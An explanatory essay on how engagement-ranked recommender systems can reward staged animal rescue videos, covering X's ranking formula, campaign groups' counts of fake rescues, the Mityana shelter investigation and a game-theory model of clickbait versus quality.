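# How ranking by engagement can reward real-world harm: staged animal rescues and the feedback loops behind them

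## How can a system that only ranks videos cause harm outside the platform?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user, usually by predicting what that user will do. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and X each run one, and billions of people find much of their news and entertainment this way. Creators, the people who make and upload content, compete to be ranked high because a high rank brings them viewers and therefore income.

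Animal rescue videos are popular on these platforms. A person finds a puppy in a drain, or a kitten cornered by a snake, and saves it. Journalists and campaign groups have documented that in some of these videos, the rescuer arranged the danger. A staged rescue is one in which someone endangers or hurts an animal in order to film it being saved.

A recommender system ranks a video after it has been filmed, so the ranking can't change what happened to the animal in it. Any harm the ranking causes falls on animals used in later videos. If staged rescues rank highly, and high-ranking videos earn money, creators have a reason to make more of them. How much of the real trade this explains is a hard empirical question, but the mechanism is fairly simple, and companies have made much of it public.

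### From a stock of videos to an ordered list

Early feeds showed posts from the accounts a user followed. Later feeds added posts that those accounts shared. The newest kind, best known from TikTok, shows whatever the software predicts the user will respond to, whoever made it. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a guide from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, traces this shift and its effect on creators. A large following matters less than it did, and each post's reach depends largely on how the software rates it. An unknown account can therefore reach a very large audience with one video.

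X (formerly Twitter) has published code and documentation for its "For You" feed (X, 2026), and other large platforms work in much the same way. No company can score every post for every user while an app loads, so a fast, rough search first narrows the posts to a smaller set of candidates, typically a few hundred. X takes some candidates from accounts the user follows. It finds the rest by turning the user's history and each post into lists of numbers and picking the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

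Next, a model estimates how likely this user is to take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post. The actions include liking, replying, sharing, watching a video, lingering, following the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. Measured behaviour of this sort is what the industry calls engagement. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

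Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, so a post that seems likely to provoke them gets a lower score. The software sorts the candidates by score, with some adjustments, such as marking down repeated posts by one author, and shows the top of the list. It then logs what the user does, and engineers train later versions of the model on these logs.

Twitter published a version of this formula in 2023, the first major social media platform to do so according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, and Facebook has used a similar weighted sum. In August 2026, X also released the actual weights it uses. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a post's link counts forty times as much as a like. Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* that the release also included the filters for content that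 may break X's rules.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the sum works. Video A follows a vet who treats a stray dog over several weeks. Video B shows a man pulling a puppy out of a flooded pipe, where he had put it before he started filming.

| Predicted action | Weight | A: probability | A: adds | B: probability | B: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 8% | 0.08 |
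| Watch to the end | 2 | 30% | 0.60 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Comment | 10 | 1% | 0.10 | 4% | 0.40 |
| Share | 20 | 1% | 0.20 | 3% | 0.60 |
| Report | −100 | 0.02% | −0.02 | 0.2% | −0.20 |
| **Score** | | | **0.98** | | **1.88** |

Video B ranks above video A, although viewers like B slightly less often and report it ten times as often. With everything else unchanged, B's predicted report rate would have to exceed 1.1%, more than five times the rate in the table, for A to rank higher.

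Nobody at this imaginary platform decided to promote staged rescues. The engineers chose weights for broad types of user action, and the model learned from past behaviour which videos attract those actions. In 2010 Facebook's engineers still set by hand how much a photo should count relative to text. X says it has removed every such hand-made feature from its system, so there are few points at which an employee would have to ask what kind of video is doing well, or why.

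### Why engagement is only a proxy

Builders usually train a recommender system to increase some mix of engagement measures, which is called the system's objective. Engagement is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what a company may want, such as advertising revenue, contented users, or even a healthier public debate. None of these goals gives a usable signal about whether to show a particular person a particular video at a given moment, but engagement does because, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute guide, each item in a feed produces immediate feedback about whether and how the user responded.

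The proxy is also closely tied to the company's income. According to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune their feeds to session length, engagement and return visits because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers.

Problems start when increasing the proxy no longer serves the goal. YouTube, an early example, ranked videos until 2012 by how often people clicked on them. Misleading and sexualised thumbnails spread widely, and the company switched to ranking by expected watch time. Facebook had a similar problem after 2018, when it introduced a score for "meaningful social interactions" to favour posts from friends and family. By 2019 its staff had found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. According to the Knight guide, the change had done the opposite of what Facebook intended.

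Vendrov and Nixon argue in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that large platforms optimise for numbers that are easy to measure but only weakly correlated with what users care about. They later conceded that the evidence tying concrete harms directly to recommender systems was "quite weak and speculative". It is much easier to show that these numbers are imperfect proxies than to show what damage results from using them.

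### How attention becomes money

Monetisation is how a creator earns money from content. Some platforms pay creators a share of the revenue from advertisements that run with their videos. Some pay bonuses for reaching a certain number of views or for posting in a format the company wants to promote. Viewers can pay creators directly through tips, subscriptions or donations, and the donations may go through a payment service that the platform doesn't control. A creator with a large audience can also sell sponsorships, merchandise or the account itself.

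Donations are especially relevant to rescue videos because a viewer who believes an injured animal needs a vet has a reason to give. A staged rescue can therefore earn money even on an account with no advertising revenue. A creator may also post one just to build an audience and earn from it later.

Most of this income depends on a few hits. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute guide, the top fifth of a TikTok account's videos draw 76% of its views, and the most-watched video gets on average 64 times as many views as the median one. For YouTube, the figures are 73% and 40 times. A format that makes a hit even slightly more likely can therefore be worth a lot to a creator, including one who has no particular wish to hurt animals and would film something else if it paid as well.

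### A loop through viewers and a loop through creators

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change the world that supplies its later inputs. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) models users, creators and the recommender system as three connected parts, each with an internal state that the others affect. This arrangement contains two feedback loops, which public discussion often treats as one.

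The loop through viewers changes what people watch and want. De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate it with a toy model in which a number x between 0 and 1 stands for a person's interest in a topic. Each recommendation r pulls that interest towards itself:

next x = (1 − α)x + αr

Here α measures how easily recommendations sway the person. A system that maximises engagement shows the topic (r = 1) to anyone above 0.5 and its opposite (r = 0) to everyone else. If α is 0.2, two viewers who start at 0.55 and 0.45 will be at about 0.95 and 0.05 after ten rounds. The system has helped turn a small difference in taste into a very large one. Worries about polarisation and "rabbit holes" are about this feedback loop.

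The feedback loop through creators changes which videos get made. Creators see which videos do well, or at least which ones do well for their rivals, and adjust. De Pasquale and colleagues describe them shifting towards formats and topics that draw high engagement because they are, for example, emotionally charged, sensational or easy to share. This change in production is a supply effect. The new videos join the pool that the system ranks, people respond to them, and the next round starts from that changed pool and those responses.

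This section is about the loop through creators, which can run even if no viewer's tastes ever change. Suppose people always have liked, and always will like, watching someone save a puppy. A system that efficiently finds those people and sends them rescue videos still raises what a rescue video earns. Real emergencies with a camera nearby are in limited supply, so creators have a reason to stage them. The loop through viewers, in which recommendations change tastes, could run on a fixed library of old films. The two loops probably feed each other, since a viewer who has watched several rescues becomes more likely to watch the next. But each requires its own evidence. A study showing that recommendations don't radicalise viewers, for instance, would leave open whether they change what creators film.

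### The animal in nobody's score

Misleading thumbnails mostly waste viewers' time, but a staged rescue harms an animal. The viewer may come away moved and satisfied, the creator earns money, and the platform sells an advertisement. Harm to someone other than the viewer, creator or platform is third-party harm, which economists would call an externality.

All fifteen actions in X's formula are things a user does to a post or its author. What happened to an animal before the upload can affect the score only if users notice it and care enough to act differently. X also runs a separate filter at the end of the process to remove spam, violence, gore and other content. That filter may well catch open cruelty, but a video of a man gently lifting a puppy out of the water contains much less evidence for it to detect, because the offence lies in how the scene was set up. The more general model by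 De Pasquale and colleagues has the same gap, because it gives a state only to users, creators and the recommender system.

Ranking videos by users' values instead of engagement could give animals some protection from staged rescues, but only indirectly. Vendrov and Nixon define an aligned recommender system as one that fits the values of its users. On a narrow reading, this doesn't help the animal, since a viewer who enjoys the video has got what they wanted. But Vendrov and Nixon also want systems to follow what users would choose with more information and more time to think, and most people who watch rescue videos would presumably not choose one if they knew that the rescuer had set it up. How much this protects the animal depends on whether the platform can find out what viewers would think if they knew, and it can't learn that from clicks and watch time.

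### Where the case fits among AI harms to animals

Coghlan and Parker (2023), in *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, offer a way to classify the case. Working at the University of Melbourne, they adapted a scheme by the animal welfare scientist David Fraser into five categories:

- intentional harm that is illegal or that society condemns, such as the use of drones to find animals for the illegal wildlife trade;
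- intentional harm that is legal or widely accepted, such as farm systems that make closer confinement possible;
- unintentional direct harm, as when nobody programs a self-driving car to avoid small animals;
- unintentional indirect harm, for example through the energy use and waste that destroy habitat;
- foregone benefits, such as veterinary tools that no company finds profitable enough to build.

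In a staged rescue, the creator harms the animal on purpose, which most people condemn and many laws forbid. The platform's system rewards the resulting video, though no one at the company intended it to.

It is less clear whether the platform's share of the harm is direct or indirect. Coghlan and Parker call a harm direct when it is close to its cause in time or in the chain of events. In their text, they discuss recommender systems that promote cruelty as entertainment under direct harm, but their summary table lists a very similar case under indirect harm because such systems reinforce bad attitudes to animals. For staged rescues, "indirect" seems the better label, because the ranking affects the animal through a creator's decision. The table's reason doesn't quite fit, though, because the incentive works through the creator's income and doesn't require anyone's attitude to animals to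 get worse.

Coghlan and Parker's examples of harm through recommender systems rest largely on press accounts, so they illustrate this kind of harm better than they show its extent. The example closest to a staged rescue is the tourist selfie with a tiger or another exotic animal. Sharing these selfies on social media has reportedly promoted businesses that keep the animals in cruel conditions for visitors to pose with. As with staged rescues, the audience's liking for the pictures gives someone else a reason to supply the animals.

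The classification affects the choice of remedy. Coghlan and Parker suggest criminal and welfare law for intentional harm, and new forms of monitoring and governance for indirect harm. A court can convict the creator of a staged rescue, but the conviction doesn't change the weights in the ranking formula.

Uploading a staged rescue also differs from misusing an AI tool. Coghlan and Parker use the term "abuse" for deliberately turning a system against the purpose it was designed for, as when poachers try to break into the tracking data that rangers use to protect wildlife. Paying for bots to fake engagement comes close to that. A creator who uploads a staged rescue deceives viewers and may well break the platform's rules, but he uses the ranking system as its engineers intended, by posting a video that people want to watch.

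In the example of the two videos, the model predicted that people would finish, share and comment on Video B, and they did. Coghlan and Parker discuss recommender systems under the heading of "mistake or misadventure in operation", but this case is not a malfunction. An automated feeder that gives an animal too little food has failed at its task, and a repair would help, whereas a more accurate recommender would have found Video B's audience sooner.

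## What is known about staged animal rescues?

Video B was invented, but campaigners have been logging real videos like it since 2020. Newspapers take most of their figures on staged rescues, which campaigners usually call "fake rescues", from these counts. Journalists, vets and police have also investigated what happened off camera in a few places, especially the Ugandan town of Mityana.

### The first counts

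In 2020 Lady Freethinker, an American campaign group, searched YouTube for several kinds of animal cruelty, including animal fights and the abuse of monkeys. It found 2,053 videos with over a billion total views, according to *YouTube*, a summary from the Alliance to Counter Crime Online. Only 17 of these were staged rescues. They came from six channels and had 41.6 million views, according to World Animal Protection's *Views that abuse* (2021), for which the charity's researchers searched only for staged rescues.

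Researchers used two search terms on YouTube and kept videos in which a person stops one animal, usually a snake, an eagle or a crocodile, from killing another. They found 181 such videos, uploaded between October 2018 and May 2021. The sample leaves out rescues with no attacking animal, such as those of puppies in drains or kittens in rubbish bins. The researchers didn't require proof that a video was staged, so a genuine encounter would also have counted.

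Few of the filmed rescues were probably genuine. DJ Schuber, a wildlife biologist quoted in EcoWatch's *Cruel, Fake Animal Rescue Videos Still Prevalent on YouTube, Report Finds*, said that wildlife filmmakers can spend months or years getting their footage ethically. It is hard to believe that a channel's owner would repeatedly come across python attacks by chance while filming.

The 50 most viewed videos had 133.5 million views in total. According to the charity's press release, published by Scoop as *Sickening Animal Cruelty Videos Rife On YouTube*, one video had over 100 million of these, so the other 49 averaged less than 700,000 each. Another 47 videos went up in the ten weeks after YouTube promised, in March 2021, to act against such content. Together they had over 7 million views, more than 6 million of them from one video. Totals like these depend heavily on whether the search finds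 a single very popular video.

Later in 2021 the Social Media Animal Cruelty Coalition (SMACC), an alliance of animal protection groups, published a much larger count called *Making Money From Misery*. Over 13 months its researchers logged about 5,480 videos on YouTube, TikTok and Facebook, with 5.3 billion views, according to World Animals Voice's *Animal abuse on social media* (2021). These figures cover all kinds of cruelty, including unintentional harm, and staged rescues are only one kind. Lady Freethinker and World Animal Protection both supplied data, so this count probably includes some videos from the earlier ones.

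### The $15 million estimate

The best-known estimate of what creators earn also comes from the 2020 search. Lady Freethinker's *YouTube Profits from Animal TORTURE* estimates that the people who posted the videos earned up to $15 million and YouTube earned up to $12 million. The group applied average earnings reported by Business Insider to the videos it had found. Those videos had over a billion views, so $15 million is a little under $15 per thousand views.

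It is unknown whether anyone was paid that much. Lady Freethinker wrote that the videos "could have potentially earned" the money, and ACCO's summary adds the condition "if monetized". A video without advertisements would have earned no advertising revenue, and advertising rates vary a good deal with the subject and where viewers live.

These conditions disappeared as other sources repeated the figure. SMACC included the estimate in its 2021 report, and Surge's *Social media platforms are profiting from animal abuse* then described creators as "earning nearly $15 million". In January 2025, The Star's *Fake animal rescue videos are scams* presented the sum as the potential earnings of some 2,000 fake rescue videos.

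That last version is badly wrong, because only 17 of the videos were staged rescues. Those 17 had about 4% of the views, so if earnings were proportional to views, their creators would have earned roughly $600,000. Even this estimate assumes that every video carried advertisements at the average rate. It works out to about $100,000 per channel, which would still be a strong incentive in most of the world.

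### A count of staged rescues alone

SMACC returned to the subject in October 2024 with a report solely on staged rescues. The coalition had 29 member organisations by then, and in six weeks they collected 1,022 links from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X. *Spot the Scam* (2024), the announcement from Asia for Animals, the network behind the coalition, reports that the linked content had 572 million views.

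That total covers only 605 of the 1,022 links, according to Lady Freethinker's account of the report. The group contributed 417 links itself, exactly the number missing, so the total may omit everything it sent in. The videos with a recorded audience averaged about 945,000 views, though a few popular videos may again account for much of that.

The range of scenes was much wider than in 2021. More than a third of the videos showed apparently abandoned animals, and about a fifth showed animals trapped in or under something. Cats appeared in 42%. Some creators stuck seeds or beans to a dog's fur and then removed these "ticks" with tweezers. Creators may have started staging other scenes as platforms began to act against staged predator attacks, or these scenes may have already existed and nobody had searched for them.

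Creators asked viewers for donations in 21% of the content, usually through PayPal. Any money the rest earned must have come from other sources.

The coalition also reported that its researchers received 22% of the links as suggestions, without searching for them. This is direct evidence that recommender systems promote such videos to some people. But these researchers spent their working days looking at animal cruelty, so an ordinary user's feed might contain far fewer such videos, or none.

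### Telling a staged rescue from a real one

World Animal Protection suggests five things to check:

- whether either animal is injured or distressed before the attack begins;
- whether the setting is wrong for the species, such as a forest animal in open scrub;
- whether the animals behave oddly, for instance a python coiled only loosely around its supposed prey;
- whether the same animals or the same hole in the ground turn up in other videos from the channel;
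- whether the rescuer handles the animals roughly or keeps them close together afterwards.

SMACC's test, called A.R.C., covers more than predator attacks. "Authenticity" is about who posted the video: whether a real animal organisation is behind it, whether the account is full of similar rescues, and whether anyone reports what happened to the animal. "Reality check" is about whether a camera could plausibly have been there by chance. "Creation" is about how the video was filmed, including cuts, multiple camera angles and any delay in helping.

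Some of these signs are much stronger evidence of staging than others. In one video, a puppy had its head stuck in a bottle that someone appeared to have cut to fit. That points to staging, as does the same animal needing rescue in several videos. A delay in helping is more ambiguous, because a callous person might film a puppy that really was stuck before helping it. The lack of an organisation shows very little, since most people who rescue a trapped animal don't run a charity.

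SMACC reported how often the most common signs appeared in videos it had already judged to be fake, presumably with the help of the same signs. All of the videos lacked a genuine organisation, 88.9% showed an encounter unlikely to have happened by chance, and 80.8% came from accounts with several similar posts. Measuring how well a sign identifies fakes would also require knowing how often it appears in genuine rescues.

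Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 rescue videos are staged. A sign that appears in 89% of staged videos and 20% of genuine ones would flag 89 staged videos and 180 genuine ones, so about two thirds of the flagged videos would be genuine. Combining several signs would help, as would a vet's opinion, which SMACC sought for some of its videos. But honest rescuers also edit their videos, post many similar ones and ask for money, and people who stage rescues imitate them.

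The best evidence comes from outside the video: an X-ray, a witness, or a visit to the place where it was filmed.

### Mityana

In May 2026 BBC Africa Eye, an investigative team at the BBC World Service, published its findings from a visit to Mityana, a trading centre about 70 km from Uganda's capital, Kampala, that animal rescue activists abroad know for its sham dog shelters. The trade was already several years old. In Animal-Kind International's *Update & what we're doing about the Uganda dog & cat rescue scam*, the charity's writer recalls receiving a first enquiry about six years earlier and well over a thousand messages since. They came from animal lovers who wanted to help young men in Mityana said to be spending all their money on dogs.

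The BBC's reporters posed as newcomers to the business and learned that some shelters charge creators an entrance fee to film the owner's dogs. The creators post the videos on their own accounts with a link to GoFundMe or PayPal, so several of them can raise money for the same dogs, each under the name of a different rescue. Animal-Kind International describes finding vests with two different rescue names at a single site in the town, which fits this account.

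At one shelter, about 15 dogs shared a cage, lying in their own waste, and many looked severely underweight. The owner told the reporters that the shelter existed mainly to make money from viewers abroad. He advised them to invent a landlord threatening eviction, to fake injections by pushing a syringe into a dog's fur, and to claim that dog food cost more than eleven times its real price.

The BBC found that hundreds of GoFundMe fundraisers raised more than $730,000 for animal shelters in Uganda over five years. Nearly 40% of the fundraisers were connected to Mityana, but that doesn't show what share of the money they raised. The $730,000 may include donations to honest shelters, and it excludes donations made through PayPal. Nakatudde (2026) reported in *52 dogs rescued from alleged online scam now up for adoption* that by October a representative of a Ugandan animal welfare alliance was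 speaking of scammers making "millions of dollars", which is more than the BBC's analysis supports.

Much of this is fraud and neglect rather than staged rescue in the strict sense. But the owner said on hidden camera that some creators had gone further, cutting dogs and asking for money when they "ran out of content". He said they stopped after donors noticed and stopped giving. If this is true, it is a very clear example of people hurting animals only as long as it made money, but it is one man's word about his competitors. Nicola Baird, who founded the British campaign We Won't Be Scammed after falling for one of these appeals herself, maintains that people in Mityana still hurt dogs on purpose. The owner later denied injuring animals, though he confirmed that creators pay to film at his shelter.

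The BBC followed in detail the case of one dog, named Russet by a British user. On 8 January 2025 a 15-second TikTok video showed him lying by a road with badly injured hind legs. The caption said he had been in an accident and asked for donations. Over the next three weeks at least a dozen accounts used him in hundreds of fundraising campaigns, which raised thousands of dollars for his treatment. Another British user, who had donated without getting him any treatment, negotiated his release to a clinic in Kampala.

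Isa Lutebemberwa, the vet who operated on Russet, thought an accident unlikely because the bones had all broken in almost the same position, where someone who wanted to break them would choose to. Russet died a couple of days after surgery. The shelter owner had told the undercover reporters that Russet was his dog and had been hit by a vehicle. But when the BBC later sent him pictures, he said he didn't recognise the dog. The BBC concluded that nobody can establish for certain what caused the injuries.

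Even if Russet's injury was an accident, the fundraising gave the people who held him a reason not to treat him, since he brought in money for as long as he looked badly hurt. Baird believes the donations prolonged Russet's suffering. This harm is separate from staging, and the test for staged videos could miss it because the injury in the video might be real and accidental.

In 2023, police in Mityana took 24 severely injured dogs from a sham shelter and arrested three people, whose case ended with a warning. On 10 May 2026, six days after the BBC's documentary aired, police and animal groups raided two adjacent shelters there and removed or took charge of 52 dogs and six cats. Police arrested one man. The BBC (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty to killing an animal in an unnecessarily cruel manner and that the court remanded him in custody until 27 May.

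The documentary probably hastened the arrest, but the case was older. The warrant was part of a 2025 court file, according to Nile Post's *Man Arrested in Mityana Over Animal Cruelty Linked to Online Rescue Scam*. Accounts differ on who is prosecuting. The BBC called it a private prosecution by a Ugandan legal group, paid for by We Won't Be Scammed, whereas Lady Freethinker, which helped care for the animals, wrote that the state attorney had presented the charge. In October, some of the rescued dogs were offered for adoption at a dog show in Kampala. Nakatudde's report on the event mentions no verdict, and earlier press coverage gave no outcome.

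Police carried out a second operation on 12 June. In *Police rescue abused dogs in Mityana, three suspects nabbed*, Asiimwe (2026) quotes a police spokesman who described broken limbs and severed tails as intentional injuries. Police planned to take three suspects to court for cruelty. Asiimwe writes about illegal "dog care houses" and doesn't mention filming or online donations, so the article supports the claim that people in the town were hurting dogs but doesn't show why they did it.

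Animal-Kind International, which belongs to the alliance that took in the animals, has cautioned that the BBC documentary contained "some questionable information" and that later coverage contained much more, but it doesn't specify which parts. The evidence that shelters were rented is fairly strong, since the owner later confirmed it. It is much less certain how many dogs people deliberately injured, and how recently.

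At least one person has admitted to hurting animals for donations. A man in Henrico County, Virginia, pleaded guilty to animal cruelty and computer fraud after torturing cats to raise money from people who thought they were helping sick animals. The court sentenced him to 15 years in prison, according to Croxford (2026), *Strongest-Ever Animal Abuse Sentence in Virginia Given in Brutal Cat Torture Scheme*. His plea does not establish whether a recommender system helped him find donors.

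### The 2026 count

The most recent count comes from Lady Freethinker's *Animal Cruelty Goes Viral*, published in September 2026. Four researchers searched Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in May and June, for about three hours a day on most weekdays. They logged 1,657 links, of which 188 were fake rescues: 73 on Facebook, 56 on YouTube, 53 on TikTok, six on Instagram and none on X. Monkey abuse (786 links) and animal fighting (460) were much larger categories.

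The 2026 total includes 669 links from the group's 2025 report that were still live when the researchers checked them, and 988 new ones. The researchers left out the pages of sham rescue organisations, so the total probably omits much of the Mityana trade.

The report's total of 1.04 billion views appears to cover all four of its categories, so it can't be used as the audience for staged rescues alone. The total is also incomplete. Facebook, which supplied 63% of the links, often shows no view count for its short videos, and the researchers had to omit many of them.

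### Why the counts can't show how common the practice is

Lining up the staged rescues from each search gives an odd picture.

| Count | Where and how | Staged rescues |
|---|---|---|
| Lady Freethinker, 2020 | YouTube; keywords for many kinds of cruelty | 17 |
| World Animal Protection, 2021 | YouTube; two search terms for predator attacks | 181 |
| Asia for Animals, 2024 | Five platforms; six weeks on staged rescues alone | 1,022 |
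| Lady Freethinker, 2026 | Five platforms; two months on all kinds of cruelty | 188 |

The searches differed in what people looked for, where they looked and how long they spent, so neither the apparent sixtyfold rise nor the later fall of more than 80% should be believed.

The number of links researchers log can depend entirely on how much time they have. Lady Freethinker logged 2,341 links of all kinds in its 2025 report and 1,657 in its 2026 report, but it attributes the drop to a lack of time and thinks just as much content was available. Its researchers "never ran out of links to log", so a larger team would presumably have found more.

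World Animal Protection had better grounds for claiming growth, since it used upload dates from a single search. Seventy of its videos dated from 2021, which the charity called a worrying upsurge. But the search, run in mid-2021, could only find videos that were still online. Older videos had had more time to be taken down or deleted by their creators, which makes recent months look busier than they were. The charity's chart also plots the cumulative number of videos, which can't go down.

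Comparisons between platforms have a similar weakness, because the counts depend partly on how the videos were found. In SMACC's 2021 count, 89.2% of the videos were on YouTube, which World Animals Voice says is because they are easier to find there. In 2024, YouTube's share of the staged rescues was 23%. Some creators may have moved to other platforms, but the researchers had also widened their search. Asia for Animals' *Cruelty for Clicks*, which covers links sent in by the public, cautions that a large number of reports about Facebook doesn't necessarily mean there is more cruelty on it.

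The biggest gap is that none of these searches recorded how many ordinary rescue videos there were, so their results can't show what share of views or uploads staged rescues make up. A thousand staged rescues could be one in ten of all rescue videos or one in ten thousand. The reports' counts also can't be added together, because the same groups contribute to several reports and carry links over from one year to the next.

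The counts provide a minimum. Even if SMACC's reviewers were wrong about half of their 1,022 links, several hundred apparently staged rescues were online in the autumn of 2024, and at least some had very large audiences. Estimating prevalence would require taking a random sample of views and checking every rescue video in it for signs of staging.

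## Why does ranking by engagement change what creators make?

An obvious guess is that people stage rescues because the videos make money. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose, can help show when that would be true. A creator's best choice of video depends on what rivals upload, because few videos can be at the top of a feed. Theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a state in which no creator would gain by changing what they make if the others kept making the same things.

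*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) has the model that best fits staged rescues, because it separates two ways of raising engagement. One is quality, which takes effort and makes a video better for the viewer. The other is a gaming trick, which raises engagement but, in this model, makes the video worse. The paper's examples of tricks include misleading thumbnails, offensive language that provokes people into sharing a post, and videos that keep people watching after they have stopped enjoying themselves.

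### A contest for one viewer

The game has three steps:

1. Each of two or more creators chooses an amount of quality and an amount of tricks, makes one video and pays for it.
2. A viewer arrives. The platform sets aside any video that the viewer would rather skip, and shows the most engaging of the rest.
3. The creator of that video earns 1. The others earn nothing, and nobody gets their costs back.

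So a creator's expected profit is the probability that the platform shows the video, minus the cost of making it. In the simplest version of the model, with q for quality and g for gaming tricks, everything else is a straight line:

engagement = q + g

cost = q + γg

viewer's benefit = q − g/t + α

Here γ is the effort a trick takes if a unit of quality takes 1, t is the viewer's tolerance for tricks, and α is the value to the viewer of a video made with no effort. The viewer watches only if the benefit is at least zero.

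All the model's results depend on the assumption that γ is less than 1, which makes tricks the easier way to raise engagement. This assumption is easy to believe for a social media post, where adding a few inflammatory words takes seconds and checking the facts can take hours. It is also plausible for animal rescues, since arranging an encounter between a python and its prey is much quicker than waiting for one.

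Suppose that a unit of quality costs a creator 1, a trick costs 0.2, and each adds 1 to engagement. (The units are arbitrary here, so the prize of 1 doesn't apply.) If a video needs an engagement of 10 to reach the top of the feed, getting there with quality alone costs 10. Replacing a unit of quality with a trick saves 0.8, so the creator will replace as much as viewers allow. If viewers reject any video with more tricks than quality, the cheapest way to reach 10 is 5 units of each, which costs 5 + 1 = 6.

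### Why the better videos have more tricks

The same reasoning leads to the first main result of Immorlica and colleagues, which is that tricks and quality rise together at equilibrium. A creator who wants more engagement adds tricks first, because they take little effort, and stops when any more would make viewers refuse the video. To gain more engagement after that, he has to add quality, which makes viewers willing to put up with more tricks. So if one video has more tricks than another, it has at least as much quality.

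In the model, the creator who spends the most on a video also gives it the most sensational title, whereas people commonly think of clickbait as something creators use when they have nothing better to offer.

In equilibrium, each creator picks at random from a range of videos, because the contest works like an auction in which losers also pay their bids. If everyone made the same video, any one of them could win by adding slightly more. But once the bids had climbed high enough, several creators would each be spending nearly the whole prize for only a chance of winning it, and would do better to make something cheap. With two creators, γ = 0.2, t = 1 and α = 0, each chooses an amount of tricks between 0 and 0.83, with every amount equally likely, and adds the same amount of quality. Creators make no profit on average, because the expected winnings from each of these videos equal its cost.

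Tricks and quality rise together most clearly when all viewers have the same tolerance for tricks. If tolerance varies, some creators aim at fussy viewers and others at tolerant ones. Tricks and quality still rise together among videos aimed at the same group, but a video for tolerant viewers can have more tricks and lower quality than one for fussy viewers.

Immorlica and colleagues also looked for this pattern in Twitter data. They used an existing survey of 1,730 people who answered questions about the top ten tweets in two versions of their feed, one ranked by engagement and one in chronological order. They measured tricks by the reader's rating, from 0 to 4, of how angry the author seemed, and quality by the number of likes. The two had a weak positive correlation of 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For tweets that weren't about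 politics, the correlation was 0.05 in the ranked feed and close to zero in the chronological one.

This evidence is weak. A like is itself a form of engagement, so if anger attracts likes, the correlation would appear even if the angry tweets were no better than the calm ones. Likes also correlate positively with many other emotions in the same data, including pleasant ones, which suggests that people like emotional tweets in general. And a survey taken at one time can't show whether anyone changed what they posted in response to the ranking, which is the part of the theory that matters most for staged rescues.

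### Costlier tricks can mean worse videos

In the model, a platform that makes clickbait harder to produce can lower the average quality of what viewers watch. This happens when all viewers have the same tolerance for clickbait.

The reason is that the prize limits what a creator will spend. Nobody pays more than 1 to win 1. If tricks are free, the whole budget goes into quality, with tricks added on top. If tricks cost something, creators still need them to compete, so they pay for them with money that would otherwise have gone into quality. For two creators with t = 1 and α = 0, the model's formulas give these averages for the video that the viewer ends up watching:

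| Price of a trick | Average quality | Average tricks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, because creators waste effort working out how to game a secret one. They cite Twitter's release of its code in 2023 as a step in the right direction.

The last column of the table shows that when tricks are easier, creators use more of them as well as making better videos. That may be a fair exchange for a silly thumbnail, because the viewer who puts up with it also gets the better video. But a puppy put in a drain for a staged rescue doesn't benefit from a better video. So the result is no reason to make cruelty easier, even if all its assumptions hold.

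The effect on quality also depends on how alike viewers are. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with N groups of viewers whose tolerance for tricks differs widely. Even when tricks take creators no effort, average quality in these cases is at most 1/N, compared with 2/3 if the platform could rank by quality directly. Each creator can hope to win only one small group, so they put in only as much effort as that group is worth to them.

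### Worse than a random feed

The third result is that viewers can be better off with a random feed than with one ranked by engagement. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for the case where all viewers are alike and α, the value to the viewer of a video made with no effort, is positive. If the platform picked at random from the videos that the viewer would be willing to watch, extra engagement would no longer improve a creator's chances of being shown. Creators would therefore put no effort into quality or tricks, and every video would be worth α to the viewer.

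Under engagement ranking, creators keep adding tricks until watching is barely worthwhile, and any quality they add makes room for more tricks. Viewers get almost no benefit from the better videos, so they would prefer videos nobody has worked on. With two creators, α = 1, t = 1 and tricks at 0.2, the formulas give an average benefit of about 0.01 under engagement ranking and 1 under random recommendation.

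The size of this gap is not an estimate for any real platform. Videos in the model differ in quality and tricks but have no subject, so a recommender system can't do its most useful job, such as finding cooking videos for people who like cooking. A random feed on YouTube would be mostly irrelevant to whoever was watching. Even within the model, the gap disappears if an effortless video is worth nothing to viewers, because both feeds then leave them with zero. A related version of the model with two kinds of viewers can favour either feed, depending on how far apart their tolerances are.

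Ranking by engagement can even reduce engagement. Choosing the most engaging video from a fixed set produces the most engagement, but ranking also changes which videos creators make. When viewers vary a great deal in tolerance, creators aiming at small groups make such poor videos that the platform would have got more engagement by rewarding quality. This doesn't happen when viewers are identical. A platform can't observe quality directly, though Immorlica and colleagues suggest that occasional feedback from users might be a rough substitute.

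### When viewers don't see the trick

In all of these results, viewers limit how much trickery creators use. Viewers know how much a video contains, dislike it, and leave if there is too much. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that real people often can't judge a video before watching it, but assume perfect judgement for simplicity. People often can't judge a staged rescue even after watching it.

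The earlier example shows how much this matters. The target is still an engagement of 10, and a trick still costs 0.2.

| What viewers accept | Quality | Tricks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tricks | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| As many tricks as quality | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Four times as many tricks as quality | 2 | 8 | 3.6 |
| Any number of tricks | 0 | 10 | 2 |

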